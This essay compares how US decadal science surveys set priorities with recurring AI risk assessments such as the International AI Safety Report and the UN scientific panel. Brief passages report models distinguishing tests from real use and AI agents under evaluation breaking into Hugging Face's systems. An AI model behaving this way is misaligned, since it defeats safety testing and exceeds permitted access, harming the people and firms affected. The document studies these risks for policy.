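# What decadal scientific surveys teach about designing periodic AI risk assessments

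## How a decadal survey works

A decadal survey is a report, produced about every ten years under the US National Academies, in which a scientific field reviews its state and ranks what the government should fund next. Astronomers wrote the first one in 1964. Other space sciences adopted the practice after 2000, and NASA now relies heavily on the surveys to plan its science missions. Unlike most expert advice, a survey puts its recommendations in order of priority. A committee that ranks a Mars rover above a Europa orbiter, and a Europa orbiter above a Uranus orbiter, is telling many colleagues that their projects must wait.

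Governments have also recently begun to commission recurring reports on artificial intelligence. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are both new, and both are meant to inform governments regularly about what AI systems can do and what dangers they bring. Scientists have used decadal surveys for about sixty years to get a large and competitive field of experts to agree on advice that governments can act on. Whether any of that practice carries over to AI depends on how the surveys work.

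### Who asks, who writes, who acts

The National Academies are a private, nonprofit institution of scientists, engineers and physicians. Congress chartered their oldest part in 1863 to advise the government, but they are not part of it and mostly work on request. Older surveys carry the name of the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, because the Academies' reports were published under that name until 2015, according to the reference page *National Academies* on the news site SpacePolicyOnline.

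The request comes from a sponsor, an agency that pays for the survey and agrees to take its results seriously. NASA is the main sponsor, and federal law requires it to commission the surveys (Charo 2026, *Decadal Surveys*, slides by a senior National Academies staff member). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds ground-based telescopes, has sponsored the astronomy surveys since they began. The Department of Energy, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the US Geological Survey have also sponsored surveys relevant to their programs.

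A survey committee of about 15 to 20 senior scientists and engineers writes the report, and only the committee makes the report's recommendations. Panels of 10 to 15 specialists advise the committee, each covering one part of the field. Committee and panel members are all unpaid, and Charo puts their total at 80 to 100 for a typical survey. Charo says committee members are supposed to "wear big hats", meaning that a Mars specialist should think about the whole solar system.

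The sponsors are the surveys' formal audience. Congress and the White House budget office also read them to check an agency's plans against a documented consensus. According to *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015), a National Academies committee's review of the survey process, members of Congress and their staff often praise the surveys as an alternative to science policy driven by special interests. This is also why the Academies want scientists who lost out in the ranking not to bypass it by lobbying.

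### From eight astronomers to five fields

The 1964 report, written by eight astronomers under A. E. Whitford with no panels, argued for more ground-based optical and radio telescopes. By 2010 the astronomy survey had 23 committee members, nine panels and six study groups, and it received more than 500 white papers and proposals from the field. Five of the nine panels chose the scientific questions and then disbanded, and the other four worked out which telescopes and spacecraft could answer them.

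Most of the increase in headcount came between the first astronomy survey and the second, which in 1973 had 23 members and nine panels. The 1991 survey had a smaller committee of 15 and as many as 15 panels. Since then, procedure has changed more than size. Statements of task have become longer and more specific. In 2008 Congress told NASA to require independent cost estimates for the missions a survey recommends, as well as decision rules, which are published instructions for changing the priorities if, for example, the budget falls.

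Five space science fields now run on the cycle.

| Field | First survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy and astrophysics | 1964 | *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2021) |
| Planetary science and astrobiology | 2003 | *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2022) |
| Solar and space physics | 2003 | *The Next Decade of Discovery in Solar and Space Physics* (2024) |
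| Earth science and applications from space | 2007 | *Thriving on Our Changing Planet* (2018) |
| Biological and physical sciences in space | 2011 | *Thriving in Space* (2023) |

A new Earth science survey for 2028 to 2037 and a midterm assessment of the 2021 astronomy survey were in progress in the autumn of 2026, according to the National Academies' *Space Science Decadal Surveys*. Outside the space sciences, committees have written similar reports for oceanography, nuclear physics, plasma physics, condensed-matter physics and civil aeronautics. In 2025 the National Academies published a particle physics report with a 40-year horizon.

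Different fields organize their survey panels differently. Planetary scientists organize theirs by destination, such as Mars or the giant planets, while the first Earth science survey organized them partly by benefit to society, with a panel on human health and security. The 2015 review concluded that no single template fits every discipline.

### One survey from start to finish

The second planetary science survey is a good example because its committee recorded the dates of its work in the preface to the National Research Council's *Vision and Voyages for Planetary Science in the Decade 2013-2022* (2011). The survey took 20 months from the committee's first meeting to the public release, within the usual range of 18 to 24 months.

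In December 2008 Edward Weiler, then head of NASA's science directorate, asked for a new survey, and the leaders of NSF's astronomy division seconded the request. Before a committee can start, the sponsors and the Academies have to agree on a statement of task, which says what the survey must and must not consider. This can take up to a year. In this case NASA and NSF provided the statement with input from the White House budget office, according to *Vision and Voyages For Planetary Science in the Decade 2013-2022*, a set of slides by the survey's chair, Squyres, that shares the report's title. The committee had to produce a review of what scientists knew about the solar system, an inventory of the main open questions, and a ranked list of medium and large missions to begin between 2013 and 2022. It also had to design a plan that NASA could carry out in full with its expected funding. The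 survey excluded planets around other stars because astronomers were writing their own survey at the same time.

The Academies then appointed 16 people to the survey committee, which planetary scientists called the steering group, and 54 more to five panels. Steven Squyres of Cornell University chaired the committee. Five of its members also served as vice chairs of the panels, so each panel was represented when the committee compared the panels' preferences. Besides professors, the committee included staff from NASA's own research centers and a retiree from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin.

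Much of the committee selection for the Earth science survey now under way happens in public. The National Academies invited suggestions for experts in May 2026. They later posted a provisional committee and took comments on it until December 3, according to their *Decadal Survey for Earth Science and Applications from Space 2028-2037 (ESAS 2028)*. Each nominee also confidentially discloses possible conflicts of interest.

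Once a committee exists, it asks the rest of the field for white papers, which are short submissions that argue for a question, a project or a reform. For the current Earth science survey, the National Academies' request for information, *Decadal Survey for Earth Science and Applications from Space 2028–2037*, limited white papers to seven pages, excluding figures and references. Anyone proposing a scientific target had to explain why the question mattered, how a given measurement would help answer it, how precise the measurement needed to be, and how likely it was that the measurement could be made within the decade.

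Planetary scientists submitted 199 white papers, which had 1,669 authors and endorsers in total, according to the slides. The papers were due on September 15, 2009, so the panels had them before their second meetings. The committee also held more than a dozen town halls at scientific conferences and webcast the open sessions of its meetings, but Squyres calls the white papers the main input. The panels invited many of the papers' authors to present.

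In the first round of sorting, each panel reviewed what was known about its own part of the solar system, chose the questions that a decade of work could address, and proposed spacecraft to address them. Each panel met three times, the usual number, between August 2009 and May 2010. The committee held five full meetings, where five or six is usual. Panel and committee meetings alternated so that the two groups could exchange drafts and questions.

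To find out whether engineers could build the proposed missions, the committee had 25 candidates studied in detail at three design centers: NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, its Goddard Space Flight Center, and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Each study team included at least one panel member as a "science champion", whose job was to keep the engineers from compromising the mission's scientific purpose. Critics had faulted earlier surveys for recommending missions without enough regard to cost or technical difficulty. This time the most promising designs went to the Aerospace Corporation for a cost and technical evaluation (CATE), an independent estimate of a mission's cost and risk.

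The next step, which the Academies call integration, was the hardest. Each panel had ranked the missions within its own subject, but only the survey committee could rank across subjects and decide whether Mars should come before Europa. Cost estimates strongly influenced its ranking. The committee put a sample-collecting Mars rover first among the large missions and a Europa orbiter second, but recommended both only in cheaper versions than the ones the engineers had studied. The panels' reports appeared in the same volume but have no official standing, so a reader who finds a stronger endorsement of a mission in a panel chapter cannot cite it as the consensus of the field.

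The first full draft was ready in September 2010. In early October, the Academies sent it to 18 outside reviewers, including Roger Blandford, who had just chaired the astronomy survey. Reviewers in this system check only that the evidence supports the conclusions and that the report covers the whole statement of task without going beyond it. They do not second-guess the committee's judgment, endorse the result, or see the final version before its release. Two other scientists made sure that the committee had considered every comment. After revisions over the winter, the National Research Council approved the report on February 23, 2011. NASA and NSF received it two days later, and the public received it on March 7.

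Squyres had town halls scheduled in ten American cities by mid-April to explain the ranking to the people it affected. The survey committee disbands when the report is published. After that, nobody has the authority to amend the ranking on the field's behalf, although standing committees at the Academies monitor progress and a midterm assessment follows about five years later.

### What the method depends on

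This procedure relies on four notable assumptions that don't appear on the flow charts, and anyone adapting it to another subject should consider them.

The competitors in a survey share a budget. Every mission in the planetary survey would draw on the same division of NASA, so funding a Europa mission would leave less for Mars, and the agency needed to know how scientists ranked them. The shared budget also gives researchers whose missions rank lower a reason to keep supporting the survey, because they still have a stake in the total. When deep cuts threatened planetary exploration around the time of the 2011 release, scientists rallied around the survey, and Congress restored some of the money. This support has limits. The National Academies acknowledge in the 2015 review that "vocal minorities" sometimes feel short-changed, and they put great weight on everyone having had a fair hearing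 at the start. The budget also has to be roughly predictable, and it often isn't. During a blackout period lasting some months of each federal budget cycle, agencies are not allowed to tell the committee what they plan to request.

The field also needs to know which projects it could pursue. The four surveys published between 2007 and 2013 differed in how well developed these options were. The planetary committee could build on goals that standing community groups had already drafted, and NASA had the money to commission more than 20 extra mission studies at the committee's request. The solar physicists had fewer existing designs, and their contractor could do only preliminary work on a dozen concepts. The 2007 Earth science survey did the least of this work. All four committees still produced a survey, so a full catalog of worked-out options is not strictly necessary. But a committee with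 two years and a fixed budget can refine only so many ideas, and it can hardly estimate the cost of a project that nobody has sketched.

A decadal survey depends on funders being willing to follow it. SpacePolicyOnline's *National Academies* describes the priorities as "usually strictly followed, budgets permitting", and the surveys' defenders favor the first Earth science survey as an example. NASA's Earth science budget fell by more than 30 percent in real terms between 2000 and 2007. An interim report in 2005 warned that the country's system of environmental satellites was "at risk of collapse", the full survey repeated the warning in 2007, and the budget began to recover almost at once through action in Congress. This account comes from Berrien Moore, who co-chaired the survey and so is not a neutral source, and the survey may not have caused the recovery. However, the chairman of the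 House science committee publicly cited its warning in February 2007.

The record on research grants is much worse. The 2011 planetary committee wanted NASA to raise its spending on planetary research and analysis, the grants that pay scientists to work on the data, by 5 percent in the first year and by 1.5 percent above inflation every year after that. *NASA has Underspent on Research and Analysis for 15 Years* (Cartier, 2026) reports that such spending has stayed roughly flat across NASA's science programs for 15 years, despite the surveys and directives from Congress. NASA is required by law to ask for advice but doesn't have to take all of it, and a spacecraft with a name and a launch date seems easier to defend than a budget line for grants.

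Last, a survey's questions have to stay relevant for years, because a ranking that went out of date in two would be useless for missions that take much longer to launch. According to the National Academies, a survey's top-level goals "often change little from decade to decade", even where the detailed questions beneath them change faster. The 2003 planetary survey called for the return of samples from Mars and a close study of Europa. Eight years later neither had been done, and the next committee asked for them again. The first mission to come out of the 2007 Earth science survey reached orbit in January 2015, and another of its priorities, a satellite that measures the height of rivers, lakes and oceans, followed in 2022.

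This has started to constrain Earth science itself. The 2018 committee mainly specified the measurements it wanted and left the choice of spacecraft open, so that NASA could use smaller satellites and better sensors as they became available. The new survey's statement of task allows the midterm review to adjust the priorities as well as reaffirm them, because the field is changing so quickly. The survey is also on a shortened schedule. CU Boulder, where one of the co-chairs teaches, reported in October 2026 that the committee would develop its strategy over the next year. To save time, the National Academies called for white papers before the committee was formed.

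## The recurring AI risk assessments of 2025 and 2026

Most fields that use decadal surveys change slowly enough for a ten-year plan to make sense. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, changes too fast for that, and the assessments governments have set up for it come out about once a year. Two of them have an international mandate. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain and came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a UN body whose 40 members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report that July.

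Both assessments have a continuing mandate to report at intervals, whereas a survey committee disbands once its report is out. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award, chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began with a request from leaders at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They wanted a shared base of evidence for decisions about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks, and that is still the Report's mandate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, describes the aim as a common understanding of what these systems can do, what risks they bring and what techniques exist to reduce those risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The first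 edition came out shortly before a summit in Paris, and the second shortly before one in India. The team also issues shorter updates between editions.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Bengio oversaw the work and has final responsibility for it. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and three chapter leads worked under him. The other writers came mostly from universities and research nonprofits, and the contributor list shows no affiliation between any of them and a company that builds frontier AI. Nine staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran the secretariat with five people from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

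Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, India, the European Union and the UN. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, is not among the countries that the Report names. The panel, a group of 24 senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society all comment on a full draft. The senior advisers include both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued for treating AI as a normal technology. The writers then decide which comments to accept, so governments can't block any of the text.

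The 2026 edition covers eight risks in three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions covers unreliable systems and loss of control, and systemic risks covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The edition doesn't rank the eight by importance. The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition explains that, after consultations, the team narrowed the Report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the new UN panel.

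The Report makes no specific policy recommendations. A minister who reads it can learn which safeguards developers use and how well researchers think they work, but not which ones to require. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may already have happened. The Report leaves that choice to the reader. The lack of recommendations probably makes it easier for countries with very different AI policies to nominate advisers to the same document, but it also means there are no recommendations to check governments' actions against later.

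The 2026 edition looks back at the first on a single page, which lists seven developments since January 2025. One is that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes safety testing before release less reliable. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio was asked at a summit session in February 2026 what had changed between the two editions, and he pointed to the rise of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own over long periods. Both updates are about the technology. The page doesn't cover which of the first edition's judgments turned out to be wrong, or whether any government used that edition.

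### The UN panel

The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. The Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts, proposed a scientific panel in 2024, and UN member states adopted the idea that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The UN General Assembly set out the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, August 26, 2025).

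The resolution created a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must submit one report a year to the General Assembly and can also write thematic briefs. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and synthesize existing research, so the resolution does not ask the panel to run tests or experiments. The co-chairs update the Assembly and hear governments' views at most twice a year.

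More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered a worldwide call for members in the autumn of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026. Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington reports that their term runs from February 12, 2026 to February 11, 2029. UN employees could not apply. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so. The members had to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. At their first meeting, on March 3, they chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

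No more than two members of the UN's AI panel may share a nationality or an affiliation. This rule would do little harm in most sciences, but in AI it means that the United States and China have only two members each, although they hold about 75 and 15 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers. Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one each. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, calls the relation between science and politics in such bodies a "fragile equilibrium". Governments need an assessment that fits political realities, and scientists need freedom from political influence to make it credible. The membership rules favor legitimacy with the many countries that use AI without building it. As a result,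 the panel may have less first-hand knowledge of how the leading systems work, though it does include people from the private sector.

The General Assembly also limited the panel to the non-military domain, which the panel interprets strictly. Its *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) excludes military AI and lethal autonomous weapons, and treats chemical and biological misuse as outside the panel's mandate where the military is concerned. Misuse by terrorists or lone individuals is still covered. This division is awkward because the same model could help either kind of user, and an assessment of how much a model helps with designing a pathogen has to leave out some of the actors best able to use that help.

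The panel is also not guaranteed to last. Under its founding resolution, the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel during the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, more than a year before the members' terms end. The panel's *FAQ* nevertheless describes it as a standing UN mechanism, in contrast to the temporary advisory body that proposed it. The Safety Report has no founding resolution and depends on continued government support.

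### What the UN panel has published

The panel originally planned to present its first annual report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. It had about three months to prepare, during which its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. On July 1 it published a preliminary report instead. In a press release, the panel promised its first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). That report is meant to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

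The preliminary report is much broader than the Safety Report. It covers seven domains, from AI science and the economy to human rights, culture and child safety, and discusses benefits as well as dangers. The members write that they focused on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks and did not try to include them all, but they don't rank the ones they chose.

The most useful part for anyone planning the next edition may be a list of seven areas where the panel could not yet draw confident conclusions. One is whether the time AI saves on single tasks adds up to growth across a whole economy. Another is how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. The panel also counted over 40 types of governance instruments, such as laws, standards and company commitments, and found little evidence on whether they work in practice. A list of uncertain areas would be the starting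 point for recommending research in a decadal survey, but the panel mostly uses it to warn about limits in the evidence, and notes that briefs on some of the subjects may follow.

A non-prescriptive mandate is hard to follow. The preliminary report calls regular dialogue between frontier developers, governments and scientists "critical", finds that the existing venues are partial and ad hoc, and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option". It also outlines a "balanced approach" to governance that would combine binding law with voluntary measures. None of this is worded as a recommendation, but a government official could reasonably read it as one.

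The panel's first thematic brief, published on September 21, 2026, concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers had long said that loss of control requires an AI system with a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio stated that all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system. The panel found that stopping this one incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

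The panel's choice of subject was a decision about priorities. In July it had named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as possible topics for briefs, but it took up another subject first. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why this incident came first and why the panel treated it mainly as a problem of how AI models behave. They see the incident as a failure of corporate oversight that existing liability law could address, and they fear that the brief will steer governments towards technical fixes. They also object to the panel's lack of transparency.

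The criticism is partly fair. The panel did not ignore the company's conduct, since it wrote that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity. But it called the possibility that training leads agents to adopt goals of their own the "more insidious and grave concern", which is a judgment about what matters most. An assessment that publishes no ranking still has to decide what to write about first and what to call grave. Unlike readers of a decadal survey, its readers can't see how the members weighed one subject against another.

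### The two assessments side by side

The UN panel's preliminary report and the Safety Report are closely related, which matters to governments that want a second opinion. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, worked on the 2026 Safety Report, both as senior advisers. The preliminary report cites the Safety Report for several of its points on governance and takes the idea of an evidence dilemma from it. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence for their conclusions than agreement between two groups that had worked separately.

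National bodies also publish recurring documents, such as the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which Singapore's AI Safety Institute hosts. It follows a 2025 edition on research priorities for AI safety, so it is closer in subject to a decadal survey than either international assessment is. Its topics include how to control highly capable systems and how societies can respond to AI incidents. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, beginning with "least privilege", the rule that an agent should have only the access it needs for its task.

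The table compares the two international assessments with a decadal survey.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Decadal survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who mandates it | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly, resolution 79/325 | NASA, by legal duty, and other sponsors |
| Who writes it | A chair and more than 30 writers | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints | A survey committee of about 15 to 20, with advice from panels |
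| How often it appears | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with thematic briefs | About every ten years |
| Does it rank? | No, it groups eight risks into three categories | No, it sorts findings into seven domains | Yes, it ranks missions and other projects |
| Does it recommend action? | No | No, though some passages come close | Yes |
| Does it review earlier editions? | One page on developments since the last edition | Not yet, as the first full report is due in 2027 | A midterm assessment checks what agencies have done |

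### Where the comparison with decadal surveys breaks down

A decadal survey ranks things its authors want to happen, whereas an AI risk assessment that introduced a ranking would be ranking harms. Scientists who share a budget have a reason to defend a ranking even if it puts them low, but a company whose product topped a list of dangers would have no reason to defend it. Success is also harder to recognize, because everybody can see NASA launch a recommended spacecraft, but if governments prevent a cyberattack, nobody can be sure it would have happened. The UN panel also covers opportunities and could in principle rank those, but its members haven't tried.

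Much of the evidence also belongs to the companies under assessment. The planetary survey committee could request extra studies from NASA, but the Safety Report and the UN panel rely mainly on what others have already made available, and on frontier AI those others are often the developers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Their evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks includes security analyses by AI companies. *AI explained*, a UN News article by Dickinson on the preliminary report, notes that developers conduct many of the safety assessments themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable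 models themselves.

A decadal survey committee writes for specific agencies, and Congress checks those agencies' plans against the committee's report. Neither AI assessment has a comparable audience. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly only "encourages" UN agencies to consider the panel's work, in a paragraph about helping countries build AI capacity. The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year and has no regulatory power. The companies that would have to change their behavior are not obliged to respond.

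Speed is the easiest difference to measure. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In July the UN panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. Over the ten years between decadal surveys, even the slower rate would mean 17 doublings, or growth of more than 100,000 times, which mostly shows that nobody can project the trend that far. Use has also grown quickly. The February report put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, and five months later the UN panel's figure for conversational AI was over a billion.

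## How surveys rank priorities, and whether AI risks can be ranked the same way

Neither of the two international AI assessments ranks the risks it covers. Ranking them would mean comparing risks as different as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. Decadal survey committees rank subjects that seem just as hard to compare. Planetary scientists, for example, had to weigh collecting rock samples from Mars against studying an ocean under the ice of Europa. How they made that comparison is a reasonable guide to whether AI risks can be ranked.

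### From hundreds of submissions to a short list

The four survey committees that reported between 2007 and 2013 each started with between about 200 and more than 500 submissions, and their panels made most of the cuts. In Earth science, according to the National Academies' 2015 review of the survey process, seven panels reviewed more than 200 white papers. They asked how much each proposed mission would contribute to the main scientific questions, to practical uses and policy, and to the long-term record of the planet. They also asked whether the technology was ready, how well the mission would complement other satellites, and whether the program as a whole could afford it.

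The panels added ideas of their own, and the resulting list was still far longer than any agency could carry out. The survey committee then met with the panels to look for combinations, such as instruments that could share a spacecraft or an orbit. The published list had 17 missions, grouped into phases. Merging ideas meant that fewer had to be eliminated, and it probably left fewer people with nothing on the list.

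The solar physicists used a narrower process. They asked for white papers only on scientific questions and received nearly 300. Three panels turned these into scientific "imperatives" and sketched missions that could meet them, and each panel sent its favorites to a design team. Few missions were still viable after the cost estimates came in, which made the final ranking easier to settle. Among new initiatives, the committee ranked DRIVE, a package of modest investments in research, first and more frequent launches of small missions second.

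Every committee applied several criteria at once. They typically asked whether a project would transform a subject or only add to it, how many other subjects would benefit, how much new technology it needed, and whether the public would gain anything. The National Academies offer no formula for combining the answers and describe the exercise as "apples versus oranges versus plums versus grapes".

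### Two ways to organize the panels

The 2010 astronomy survey gave questions and projects to separate panels because people who have spent years on a telescope tend to think the most important questions are the ones it can answer. The five science panels each wrote four questions and named one or two "discovery areas" with unusual potential for new findings. This produced 20 questions and six discovery areas, all of equal standing. The committee didn't ask the panels to rank their questions, and the panels didn't want to.

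The four project panels specialized in techniques, such as radio telescopes on the ground or observatories in space, and had little contact with the science panels. Research teams had already submitted proposals, and the project panels ranked these by how well they could answer the questions. Projects that an earlier survey had recommended but nobody had built had to compete again.

The survey committee made the final ranking across all four lists. It favored projects that addressed questions in more than one branch of astronomy, and also considered technical readiness, value to the nation and the health of the profession.

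In the 2011 planetary survey, the same five panels handled both the questions and the missions. The survey committee merged the panels' questions into three themes: how the solar system formed, where life might exist, and how planets change over time. The panels ranked their missions only after receiving the engineers' designs.

The committee ranked missions from different panels by four criteria: science return per dollar, balance among destinations and mission sizes, technical readiness, and available trajectories. Engineers and cost estimators could supply the costs, but the committee had to judge the science return itself. Because balance counted, a good mission to a neglected planet could beat a slightly better one to Mars. Unlike its predecessor in 2003, however, the committee reserved no share of the program for any particular destination. Trajectories mattered because spacecraft can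 reach most destinations only if they leave in certain years, and launch windows were one reason the committee preferred Uranus to Neptune.

Running two sets of panels one after the other strained the astronomers' two-year schedule, but it gave them a list of questions that nobody had written to suit a project. Research teams have since cited that list as independent evidence that their proposals matter. The planetary panels could adjust their questions and missions to each other as they learned more, but they were more at risk of writing questions to suit a mission, which the astronomers had tried to avoid.

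The latest surveys in both fields broadly kept these designs. For *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s*, six science panels wrote 24 questions, and separate panels evaluated projects. The survey ranked a telescope about six meters across that could study planets like Earth first among large space missions, but recommended that NASA spend several years on the technology before committing to build the telescope. *Origins, Worlds, and Life*, the planetary survey, set out 12 questions and ranked missions that could help answer them. A Uranus orbiter and probe came first among new large missions, up from third in 2011, because NASA had since taken up versions of the two missions above it. A combined orbiter and lander for Saturn's moon Enceladus came second.

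### The argument over ranking science first

At a 2012 workshop, managers of NASA's science divisions suggested that survey committees rank scientific goals and leave the means mostly to the agency. NASA then had the idea written into the statement of task for the 2015 review. Under the proposal, a committee would publish a ranking of the goals, wait while NASA and the scientists designed missions to match, and then rank the missions in a second report.

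The review committee rejected this, mainly because it thought nobody can rank science across a whole field on scientific grounds alone. Its example was two of the astronomers' questions, whether habitable worlds exist around other stars and how black holes grow. On which is more important, it wrote, "Who can say? Anyone. Who can know? No one." Once a survey committee knows what each project could achieve and roughly what it would cost, it can at least ask where the available money would bring the most progress. The review committee thought every previous survey had depended on this step.

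It also had practical objections. Pausing midway would push a survey beyond two years and make it too expensive. A long list of equally important questions, like the one the 2010 science panels had produced, would give mission designers little guidance. Scientists from the planetary, solar and Earth science surveys also insisted that splitting the process would break a method that had worked for them.

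The practical objections seem sound, but the main argument is weaker than it first appears. Nobody had tried and failed to rank the science of a whole field. The astronomy panels stopped at 20 questions because nobody asked them to go further, so their experience shows only that they were reluctant. Cost estimates can't settle whether black holes matter more than habitable worlds, because a committee that ranks by science return per dollar still has to judge the science return. The National Academies acknowledge that scientific priorities drive the ranking of missions even where nobody has ranked the science explicitly.

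Feasibility studies rule out missions that are too expensive, need technology that doesn't exist, or have no launch window in the right decade. The committee then has to make only a few difficult comparisons, between specific projects it knows a good deal about. This seems a better explanation of why the method works than the claim that costs make different kinds of science comparable.

A very important question can still rank low because no team has a mature project to answer it. The National Academies accept that committees may defer high-priority science for this reason. They suggest that standing committees and midterm reviews look for changes in the science between surveys, so that new subjects have time to develop projects. For example, evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating emerged midway through the process that led to the 2001 astronomy survey and changed the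 priorities of cosmology between one survey and the next.

The review committee was not neutral about the process. Its members included the chairs of the 2010 astronomy survey and the 2013 solar survey, as well as an employee of the Aerospace Corporation, which had done the cost estimates. However, the committee turned down NASA's proposal even though NASA was the review's only sponsor.

### NASA's case against detailed instructions

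NASA's managers had a good reason for their proposal, since budgets and technology change faster than scientific goals. A survey committee that specifies a spacecraft design fixes the part of its advice most likely to go out of date. The managers complained that detailed designs put NASA in a "straightjacket". The agency also has to consider foreign partners, the workforce at its own research centers, and instructions from Congress and the White House, so a design that suits the scientists may not suit all of these.

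Seeking reliable cost estimates makes this worse. Estimators can't price a vague idea, so a committee that wants a firm figure adds details until they can. Readers may then treat those details as instructions, and engineers who think of a cheaper way to answer the same question can feel that the survey rules it out.

The review committee agreed with most of this and proposed a compromise called the "reference mission", a worked design showing that some spacecraft could do the science for roughly a given price. NASA remains free to build a different spacecraft. The medium-sized missions in the 2011 planetary survey were reference missions, but the Europa orbiter in the same survey was a specific design that the survey committee wanted. The National Academies ask future committees to say clearly which kind they mean.

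Reference missions seem to be the right answer to NASA's complaint. They give a committee the rough costs it needs to rank projects without tying the agency to one design. They could be more useful for AI than for space science, because AI technology changes much faster.

### An expert ranking of 24 AI risks

The AI Risk Repository, a database at MIT, already provides a first round of sorting for AI risks. It groups most of the 1,725 risks listed across 74 published frameworks into 24 categories. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how bad each category could be.

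Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see how everyone else answered and why, and can change their own answers. This is meant to let them learn from each other's reasons without deferring to whoever is most senior. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to work on AI risk and governance. Each expert rated only the risks they knew well, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

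For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Harm was catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like privacy or democracy. An expert who put 20 points on the top level was estimating a 20 percent chance of catastrophe from that risk by late 2030.

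The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue what they already do. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
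|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10 percent. Three of them are in the table, and the other two were environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). None of the 24 fell below 5 percent. Adding these figures would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because a single event could fall under several categories. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance.

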